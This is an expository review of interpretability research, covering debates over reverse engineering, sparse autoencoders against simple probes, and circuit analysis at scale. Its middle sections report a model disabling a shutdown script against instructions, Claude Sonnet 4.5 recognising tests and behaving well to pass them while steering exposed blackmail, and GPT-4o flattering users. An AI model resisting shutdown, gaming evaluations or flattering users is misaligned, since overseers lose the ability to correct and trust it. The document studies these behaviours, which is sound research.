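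Even the strong principle would not be enough for the defenders, because the objections about scale and human effort would remain. The principle implies that an explanation exists, but the explanation might run to millions of pages and take centuries to find.

### Potts on usefulness and safety

Potts focuses more on what the field has already delivered. He says biologists are not discouraged from studying living things, and he thinks networks should be easier to understand because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. When people say engineers need results rather than theories, he replies that structural engineers would not work without models of wind.

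He also lists cases in which analysis improved models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of tracing a network's responses to find an image classifier that beat its rivals. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Causal analysis improved steering. Vision transformers improved with the addition of register tokens, extra inputs that carry no part of the image. Studying how transformers represent word order helped developers build models that can read much longer texts.

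If Potts is right about these cases, Hendrycks and Hiscott were wrong to call the returns from interpretability roughly nonexistent. But Potts counts free-form analysis of any kind as interpretability, a definition so broad that it would exclude few improvements to AI. His cases also support the pragmatists at least as much as they support Gao, because none of them required anyone to reverse-engineer a whole network.

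Potts concedes that he has no success story in safety. In 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. People noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit at any stage. Goodfire is more hopeful, arguing that OpenAI's testers had felt something was off before the release and that better interpretability tools might have let them find out what. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial tests of behaviour for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working. He also advises the field to diversify away from AI safety and to choose problems people care about over toy ones.

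### Replies to the four objections

Defenders answer the objection about scale by treating small networks as model organisms, which biologists study because they are convenient and share mechanisms with other species. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes scalability as a challenge still to be addressed while his team concentrates on superposition. Gao hopes that a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's first and smallest GPT model, would teach researchers how to make GPT-2 interpretable, though he accepts that his team's technique can't scale to the most advanced models.

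Studying small systems helps us understand larger networks only if the same mechanisms recur in them or the methods for finding those mechanisms carry over. The researchers who studied curve detectors could use all seven of their original arguments, with some adjustment, on high-low frequency detectors. That is encouraging, but both are simple visual features in the early layers of the same network, very different from the plans or goals of a large language model.

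On human effort, the defenders expect people to work out how to interpret a few cases and machines to do the rest. If a family of ten neurons takes three months, a network of 10,000 neurons would take 250 years by hand. In one small precedent for automation, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) set out to find automatically the kind of pattern that Cammarata had found by hand in the orientations of curves. Cammarata and colleagues add that they understood the basics of the curve family at first glance and spent the months on detail. But a machine would also have to notice when a first-glance label is wrong, which is what the slow work was for. According to the overview of Olah's note, which Filan reposted, AI may help interpretability scale "if all else fails", though Olah would prefer other ways.

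The curve research counters the complaint that researchers study techniques in isolation, since it used many techniques to check one conclusion. Räuker and colleagues also wanted researchers to combine training methods with later analysis, as Gao's team does when it trains models with few connections and then looks for circuits in them. Defenders can still argue for understanding each method before combining it with others, because two unreliable methods may be harder to diagnose when combined. That would justify waiting only if researchers can discover a method's faults by studying it alone. With 3b:379, though, the real images left open the possibility that the neuron detected clocks, and researchers needed attribution to rule that out.

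Finally, the defenders can treat a hand-picked example as an existence proof. In 2020 many researchers doubted that networks contained meaningful features, and one well-understood family of neurons was enough to answer them, even if it was hand-picked. But an existence proof doesn't show how often the method works, which an engineer needs to know. Olah and colleagues did claim that the typical neuron or direction is understandable, citing thousands of hours of study, but supporting that claim requires a random sample. Gao says that randomly selected neurons in his own team's models are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in the circuits the team isolated.

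## The pragmatists' case: partial understanding tested on useful tasks

Pragmatists think researchers can help make AI safe without fully understanding any network, provided they test what they do understand on a useful task. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out this position in December 2025 on behalf of Neel Nanda's team, which had until then aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely.

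The team made the change partly out of disappointment. It still considered near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach. SAEs left much of the activations unexplained. Networks often compensate when a researcher ablates a component, which makes the result harder to interpret. And a modern model may reason at length, call outside tools and react to what they return, which is much harder to trace than the choice of a single word.

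The team also saw new opportunities. Models had begun to do things that safety researchers had mostly theorised about, such as detecting that they were being tested. Researchers had also become better at training a chosen flaw, such as a hidden goal, into a model so they could test their methods on it.

The team claims that one more researcher would probably do more good on practical problems than on reverse engineering, and that ambitious projects should have to show results on tasks, as other projects do. It doesn't ask anyone to stop reverse engineering, and says it can't rule out that the ambitious work will succeed.

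### From a distant goal to a test

A project in the team's style starts with a "North Star", a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. This goal usually concerns future models, so researchers can't work on it directly and instead choose a proxy task on a model that exists today. If the goal is to detect deception by future systems, the proxy task might be to catch current models lying about having faked a test. The team considers a proxy good if success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

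A proxy task can be as simple as predicting, for example, that one small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. But the team won't accept a test that refers only to interpretability's own concepts. To the team, finding an SAE feature that seems to represent awareness of tests is weaker evidence than finding a steering vector that changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

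Researchers then start with the simplest methods, a rule the team calls "method minimalism". They prompt the model, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), train a probe or add a steering vector, and turn to complicated techniques only if these fail.

The team followed this rule when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist shutdown. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time, so they didn't need to examine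 its activations. The explanation may not apply to other models, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally with the clearer prompt.

Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but only for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks, after which researchers should look for a way to test their idea and drop the project if they can't find one. One project the team supervised compared a reasoning model, which had learned to work through problems at length, with its base model. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the model writes "Wait" and goes back over its work. The base model could also backtrack reasonably well when given the "Wait". The researchers guessed that training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning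 model only to signal when it should backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers chose the test after they had the idea, but the hybrid could easily have failed it.

The team says the argument assumes that the researchers' main priority is for AGI to go well and that they want their work to be useful within about ten years. The team thinks AGI could arrive in two to five years, but it also argues that research with regular feedback makes faster progress for the same effort, even if AGI is twenty years away. Gao also wants feedback, but he would get it from strict tests of whether an explanation is complete, while the pragmatists would get it from tasks that matter even to people with no interest in interpretability.

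### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before releasing it in 2025. According to Google DeepMind, the measured rate of misalignment fell unexpectedly to 0 per cent. But Sonnet had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. The score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

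Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by using a single pair of contrasting prompts to create a steering vector to represent the model's awareness of being evaluated. When the researchers subtracted this vector from Sonnet's activations during the tests, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of trials, revealing misalignment that the ordinary tests had missed.

The DeepMind team draws three lessons from this. The intervention worked even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet. SAEs did no better than the vector from two prompts, although a year earlier the team would have expected them to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. The problem also suited people who work with activations, because the obvious alternative, writing more realistic tests, is difficult when models can recognise text that another model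 wrote.

The true rate could be higher than 8 per cent, because the steering only partly removed the problem. It could also be lower if the vector contained something related to misalignment as well as awareness of tests, because the steering itself may then have caused some of the misbehaviour. The DeepMind team raises this possibility but doesn't believe it happened. The team is also unsure whether the vector represents awareness of tests or awareness of fiction, and it considers today's alignment tests highly contrived in any case.

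The choice of vector also matters. Lindsey's team found that many vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was in a test without making it blackmail anyone. A researcher who tried fifty vectors and kept the one that led to the most blackmail might only have found a way to cause blackmail. Researchers therefore need to choose the vector by how well it suppresses awareness of the test, and look at the misalignment rate only afterwards. The case is good evidence that the 0 per cent score was unreliable, but much weaker evidence for any other particular rate.

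### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. It later decided that it had learned little this way. The team changed its mind because of comparisons between SAEs and baselines, the simple methods people would otherwise use.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, using 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. They tested the probes "out of distribution", on 3,850 prompts from different datasets and with different disguises. Some of the harmful prompts contained new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such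 as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous text.

The researchers expected SAEs to do well out of distribution. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the two groups of prompts. The researchers thought a probe restricted to a few SAE features would have to rely on the concepts that matter.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the new prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. SAEs also discard some of the relevant information, since a linear probe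 trained on their reconstructions scored up to 0.048 lower out of distribution than one trained on the original activations.

Smith and colleagues do not reject SAEs on this result alone. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could do worse than a linear probe. Inspecting the SAE features also helped the researchers improve the data for the linear probe. They noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and removed such accidental differences so the probe could not learn them.

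Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made the comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They tested whether adding SAE probes would raise the test scores of a hypothetical practitioner who already has five standard methods, from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and then measures it on separate test data.

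With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The score can fall because a method may look best on the validation data partly by luck. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage on average when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare or mislabeled up to half the examples.

They also often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French words.

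Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that read a whole prompt instead of just its last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of tasks when both used the last token, and on 19.6 per cent when only the SAE probes could read the whole prompt. When they gave the baseline a good way of reading the whole prompt too, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. They recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that early results repeatedly favoured SAEs, but the advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

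*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. Potts, who defends the field's record, co-wrote it. For each of four layers in two Gemma models, the team took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features, which if anything should have favoured SAEs. To test steering, they gave the model an ordinary instruction and used each method to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. Another language model scored the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three qualities: how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

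| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a method from Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, a simple kind of steering vector, beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature, detection improved greatly but steering did not. Even then, SAEs detected concepts only about as well as a classifier that counted words, which scored 0.914.

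The steering scores in *AxBench* are also evidence against treating the Sonnet result as proof that simple vectors work well, since difference in means got barely a quarter of the score for prompting. The two results are compatible because prompting was a poor option for Sonnet. Telling a model that it isn't being tested is unlikely to work if the model is already looking for signs of a test. Steering vectors may therefore be most useful where plain instructions would fail, and *AxBench* did not test such cases.

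All three studies favour the baselines, but they are not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both probing studies, and all three relied on Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that DeepMind released. Only Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on a different company's model with different SAEs.

Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs for exploration, when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In another project that the team supervised, researchers used SAEs to find features that were active when a model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. When researchers know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a labelled dataset. It mentions one exception, a study where SAEs were better at detecting personal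 information, though not when all the text was in English.

### Results from 2026

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the labels of the SAE features were at fault. Language models had written those labels, and Wu and colleagues had themselves said that poor labels explained at least part of the result. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the tags that people put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they calculated how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They then discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the best 50 pairs. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* and matched it on several forums, but prompting still scored higher.

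Easier concepts may explain some of the improvement, since prompting also scored higher on the new labels. They can't explain all of it, because steering also nearly caught up with prompting at getting the concept into the answer. A more serious limitation is that the method needs labelled data. The same data can be used to compute a difference in means, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not run that baseline on the same tags. They showed that SAEs contain much better steering directions than *AxBench* suggested, but not that SAEs are the best way to find them. They call steering a form of controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for products. They think its value lies in checking whether a feature's label is right.

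Other work from 2026 supports the team's doubts about measuring reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

Pragmatism also has support outside DeepMind. In 2026 Orgad and colleagues called on the field to judge its findings by whether people can act on them. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), Orgad's group also noted that few findings had led to concrete improvements in performance. Aghzal and colleagues count usefulness as part of what makes something an explanation, and their own study shows how far usefulness and understanding can diverge.

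One study examined an AI agent that uses live websites. The agent ran on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and received a list of the actions available on the page at each step. In 32.6 per cent of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. A linear probe could predict this error with a score of 0.80 before the model generated any text. Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85 per cent of the errors but broke 7 per cent of the valid actions. If those rates held across the whole dataset, steering at every step would fix about 574 actions and break about 98.

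The researchers could still explain only part of why the agent made these errors. Ready-made SAEs yielded no interpretable features for the decision, and adjusting particular components of the network fixed at most 8.9 per cent of the errors. The steering direction also lost much of its effect after a minor change to how the prompt listed the actions. The result supports the pragmatists, because a direction that nobody could fully explain corrected most of the errors. But it also fits Gao's warning about relying on methods that nobody understands.

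### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Researchers can do well on a proxy task without getting any closer to the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score very well on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. Kantamneni and colleagues found a real case in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE feature distinguished the two with a score of 0.82, but mostly by responding to punctuation, since ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with a full stop. The DeepMind team advises researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to change the proxy when they find one. This is sensible advice, but it depends on researchers noticing the gap. In the ChatGPT case, they noticed it by looking at what the feature responded to.

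Some critics also worry that pragmatic projects will stop producing understanding. Studying a model's activations takes extra work, and projects that do it must now compete with methods that don't. If task scores decide which projects continue, researchers will drop a study that reveals something real about the model but scores lower than a good prompt. The steering of Sonnet fits this worry. Google DeepMind itself describes it as using the model's internals but not as interpretability, since the aim was to control the model, not explain it.

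The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly, as when researchers try to discover a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. It also requires a new method to beat the baselines, but a new explanation only has to make correct predictions that are not obvious. The second standard would protect some research into how models work, but perhaps not much. The team thinks findings about today's models matter mostly as evidence for the methods behind them, so most projects would still have to beat the baselines.

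A third objection is that nobody can plan a breakthrough. A commenter on the team's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had developed them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They want some researchers to do it, but think its appeal already attracts too many.

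Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The first commenter replied that he preferred research that would let people know in advance that a safety measure will work, because engineering also requires luck. People who think passing every available test is good enough will side with the pragmatists, while those who expect a more capable model to behave differently once the tests are over will want an explanation as well.

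### How pragmatists answer the four objections

The pragmatists agree most with the complaint about toy examples. Google DeepMind excludes toy models, and even GPT-2 small, from the settings it recommends for exploration, because researchers may end up studying quirks that don't exist in advanced models. It still allows such projects but expects researchers to make a more convincing case for why they matter.

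Pragmatists accept the scale objection to full reverse engineering, and otherwise avoid it by using methods that still work on large models. Researchers can prompt a very large model, or read its chain of thought, as easily as a small one, and probes and steering vectors still take little compute. These methods don't make it easier to trace a circuit in a large model.

The pragmatists avoid much of the objection about human effort by stopping once an explanation passes its test. The remaining work still needs skilled people. The DeepMind team says Lindsey's group succeeded partly because it had unusually good judgement about which leads to follow, and advises most researchers to work under tighter limits.

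On isolated techniques, the pragmatists agree with Räuker and colleagues that researchers should compare methods on shared tasks, but they are less keen on combining methods. The DeepMind team warns that each extra layer of complexity brings more settings to adjust and more places for bugs, so it would combine methods only when a simple one has failed.

Pragmatists can also choose their examples selectively. The steering of Sonnet is one striking success, but it doesn't show how often such attempts fail. The DeepMind team says its confidence comes from many projects rather than this case, but it doesn't say how many projects it dropped after two weeks.

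## Can circuit analysis be done on large models?

Circuit analysis could fail on large models in two ways. The experiments could require too much computing, or researchers could run them and still not understand the results. Researchers have made a good deal of progress on the first problem since 2022, and most of the remaining doubt is about the second. Circuit analysis is easiest to follow in a small model.

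### How researchers found the indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers measured how well it does this by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

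An attention head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at each token it can attend to. It attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query, and copies information from their values. One head can therefore affect another by changing what the second head copies or where it attends.

To separate these effects, the researchers used a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but swapped one head's output for the output it gave on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. The swap affected only the direct route from that head to a chosen destination. They then worked backwards from the output:

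1. They patched each head's direct route to the logits and found a few late heads that mattered. Three of them attended strongly to Mary and copied whatever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. Two others lowered the logit of the name they attended to.
2. They looked for what makes the name movers attend to Mary instead of John. Patching the routes into the name movers' queries picked out four earlier heads. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to John, so these heads normally steer attention away from him.
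3. They looked for what those four heads depend on, and found two heads that attend from the second "John" to the first and two that attend from the second "John" to the word after the first. Both pairs indicate where the repeated name first appeared.
4. They traced the second pair back to heads that copy information from each word to the next one.
5. They removed all three name movers to check for duplicates, and found eight backup heads that took over the job.

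The finished circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven groups. It does not include the blocks of ordinary neurons, known as MLPs, which the researchers left running throughout. GPT-2 small can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first are knocked out, so the circuit explains how attention heads route the names but not what the MLPs contribute.

### How the ablation affects faithfulness

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it. They replaced each activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but loses the information about who did what. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10. A common definition of faithfulness turns such scores into a fraction:

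```
faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score)
             / (full model score − fully ablated score)
```

The fully ablated score is the model's score when researchers ablate the circuit as well. Here it should be close to zero, because the averages contain no information about which name is right, so faithfulness is about 3.10 / 3.56, or 87 per cent. Wang and colleagues reported the same figure by comparing the circuit directly with the full model. Subtracting the fully ablated score matters more when a model can earn points by guessing. Suppose a model scores 85 per cent on a four-option test, its circuit scores 70, and the fully ablated model scores 25 by guessing. Faithfulness is then 45 / 60, or 75 per cent, whereas dividing 70 by 85 without the subtraction would give 82 per cent.

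A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, because the network may have other ways to produce the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the researchers chose the heads at random or removed a whole group. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the original score. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the full circuit did, even though removing heads at random easily showed that it was less complete. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the whole circuit.

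The score also depends on the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated in quite the same way. They then tested the indirect object circuit again with different choices:

- Ablating the connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score substantially.
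- Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence, instead of an average, lowered it.
- Ablating at every token, instead of only where the circuit says a head is inactive, also lowered it.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular tokens. When Miller and colleagues ran their ablations that way, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

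Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 3, or 83 per cent. Averaging the percentages for each sentence gives (200 + 60) / 2, or 130 per cent. On real sentences the second method also gave substantially higher scores. The middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so a circuit can match the model on average while matching it poorly on many sentences.

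Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If researchers set activations to zero, they destroy the information that a name should come next, and the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. If they use averages over similar sentences, that information survives and the circuit needs only to choose the name. Both methods are reasonable, but they test different things, so a score of 87 per cent on a small model can't be compared with 80 per cent on a large one unless the researchers ablated both in the same way.

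### The cost of patching every component

Patching each component separately takes one forward pass (a run of the model) per component for each pair of prompts. Patching every attention head in GPT-2 small therefore takes 144 passes. But Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand passes a second, patching them all would take a month for one pair of prompts, and researchers usually average over many pairs.

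Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Two forward passes record the activations on both prompts. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the slope of the score with respect to every activation. The estimate for each component is then a multiplication:

```
estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt
                    − activation on the original prompt) × slope
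```

This is a first-order approximation, so it treats the rest of the network's response as a straight line. Kramár and colleagues found that it can miss important components in two ways. The first is when the network's response is flat at the starting point. For example, if a neuron's total input is −1, ReLU outputs 0 and the slope is also 0, so the estimated effect is 0. But if the other prompt raises the input to 3, the neuron's actual output is 3. The same thing happens in attention when a head already attends almost entirely to one token.

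The second failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the approximation puts the indirect effect at −9.9, an error of 10 per cent, the estimated total falls to 0.1 and the component looks a tenth as important as it is.

Kramár and colleagues reduced the first error by recalculating the attention step exactly, and the second by blocking the slope through one layer at a time and averaging the results. They recommend ranking components by the estimates and then patching the top ones, which weeds out components that only looked important. Researchers can also patch random groups of the remaining components to look for any that the ranking missed, and put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

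In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang reported in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many of attribution patching's errors on a single prompt have the same sign. If most estimates are about 0.02 too low, researchers can find this out by measuring a few components exactly, then add 0.02 to the other estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, this left 17 to 26 per cent less error than using the same running time to patch the components with the largest estimates. The gains carried over to a model with 32 billion weights. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so the researchers could measure a few prompts exactly and use the results to correct averages over many others. On a fact-completion task, this cut the error in those averages by 75 to 79 per cent.

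Computing is therefore no longer the main obstacle to finding which components of a fairly large model matter most for one prompt. But Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, since components may behave differently when researchers ablate many at once. A ranked list of components also doesn't explain what any of them do.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

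Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up. Again, only a few heads directly affected the logits, but some of them did not attend to either name, which suggested more complex behaviour. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) carried out the first serious test on a much larger model in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, which studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions.

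The researchers chose a skill that smaller models lacked. On a standard set of exam questions, Chinchilla picked the correct letter 68 per cent of the time. A version with 7 billion weights got 26 per cent right, about the same as guessing, although it did somewhat better when scored on the text of the answers. The researchers studied only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it finds the answer. They used only six subjects in which it did especially well.

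Because a transformer's layers only add to the residual stream, the researchers could calculate each component's direct contribution to the logits without patching anything. Of the 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 45 supplied 80 per cent of the positive contributions. When the researchers patched all 45 with activations from another question, Chinchilla mostly switched to that question's correct letter, so these components carry the answer.

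The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. In the compressed space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers guessed that the space represented positions in a list, such as "second item".

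To test this, they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P. If the heads tracked only position, the compressed version should have worked as well as before. It recovered only a third to half of the loss in performance, so the heads seem to use both the position and the particular letters. The researchers wrote a short program to describe the heads but concluded that its variable names were only approximately right.

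Much of the circuit stayed unexplained. The researchers found some evidence about the heads that send information about the right answer to the correct letter heads, but most of the earlier steps remained unknown. They treated each MLP as a single unit without looking at its neurons. They had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They described their results as noisy and sometimes contradictory, and wanted to automate the work because it took so much labour.

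The study shows that the experiments still work on a model hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 small, and that they can narrow thousands of components down to a few dozen. Finding those components was easier than understanding how they did the task. Although the task was simple, the researchers' plausible guess was only partly right.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs do many jobs at once, so Anthropic tried building circuits from smaller parts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. In the cross-layer version, a feature at one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

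Swapping the features in for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. This test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that were easy for the original model to predict. The replacement was still too inaccurate to stand in for the original, so the researchers built a separate version for each prompt. They added the difference between the two models back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and fixed the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected version is built to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match doesn't show that the two models compute the output in the same way.

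Researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The researchers label the features and group similar ones by hand to produce a diagram that a person can read.

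*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, with 30 million features. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested the longer route in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as a step, because it is hard to see why the swap would otherwise produce that city.

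Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers chose the prompts themselves, so the share could differ for ordinary conversations. When Anthropic announced the work, it said that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

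Fixing the attention patterns leaves a serious gap, because the graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why the model attended where it did. In the indirect object circuit, the heads that detect the repeated name matter because they change where the name mover heads attend. An attribution graph of the same sentence would leave out this change in attention, which is how the model chooses between Mary and John.

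### Self-repair and the limits of search

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for a component that researchers have ablated. Ablating all three name movers should have ruined the circuit, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Researchers judging by this test alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

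Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a language model trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). Rushing and Nanda found it in several families and sizes of model, though the repair was partial and varied from prompt to prompt (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024). Lieberum and colleagues suspected that self-repair had also distorted some of their results on Chinchilla.

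Self-repair makes it harder to find every part of a circuit by ablating components one at a time. Researchers can ablate them in groups, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of components. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and Chinchilla's 5,120 heads have more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Wang and colleagues had to rely on samples and a search that might have missed worse cases.

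Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how hard it is in principle to find circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). For simple networks made only of ordinary neurons, they proved that many questions about circuits are intractable: no algorithm can answer them efficiently in every case unless a widely held assumption of computer science is false. Several of these questions stay intractable even if the network or circuit is small in some respect, or if an approximate answer is enough. They also found more modest questions that algorithms can answer efficiently.

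These results describe the worst case. Researchers regularly solve large scheduling problems that are intractable in the same sense, because real schedules are rarely as hard as the worst case. Trained networks may also have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, as the success on GPT-2 small suggests. The proofs are a bigger problem for a developer who wants to be certain that a model contains no second circuit for deception, because a search that usually works could still miss one.

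### Training models with fewer connections

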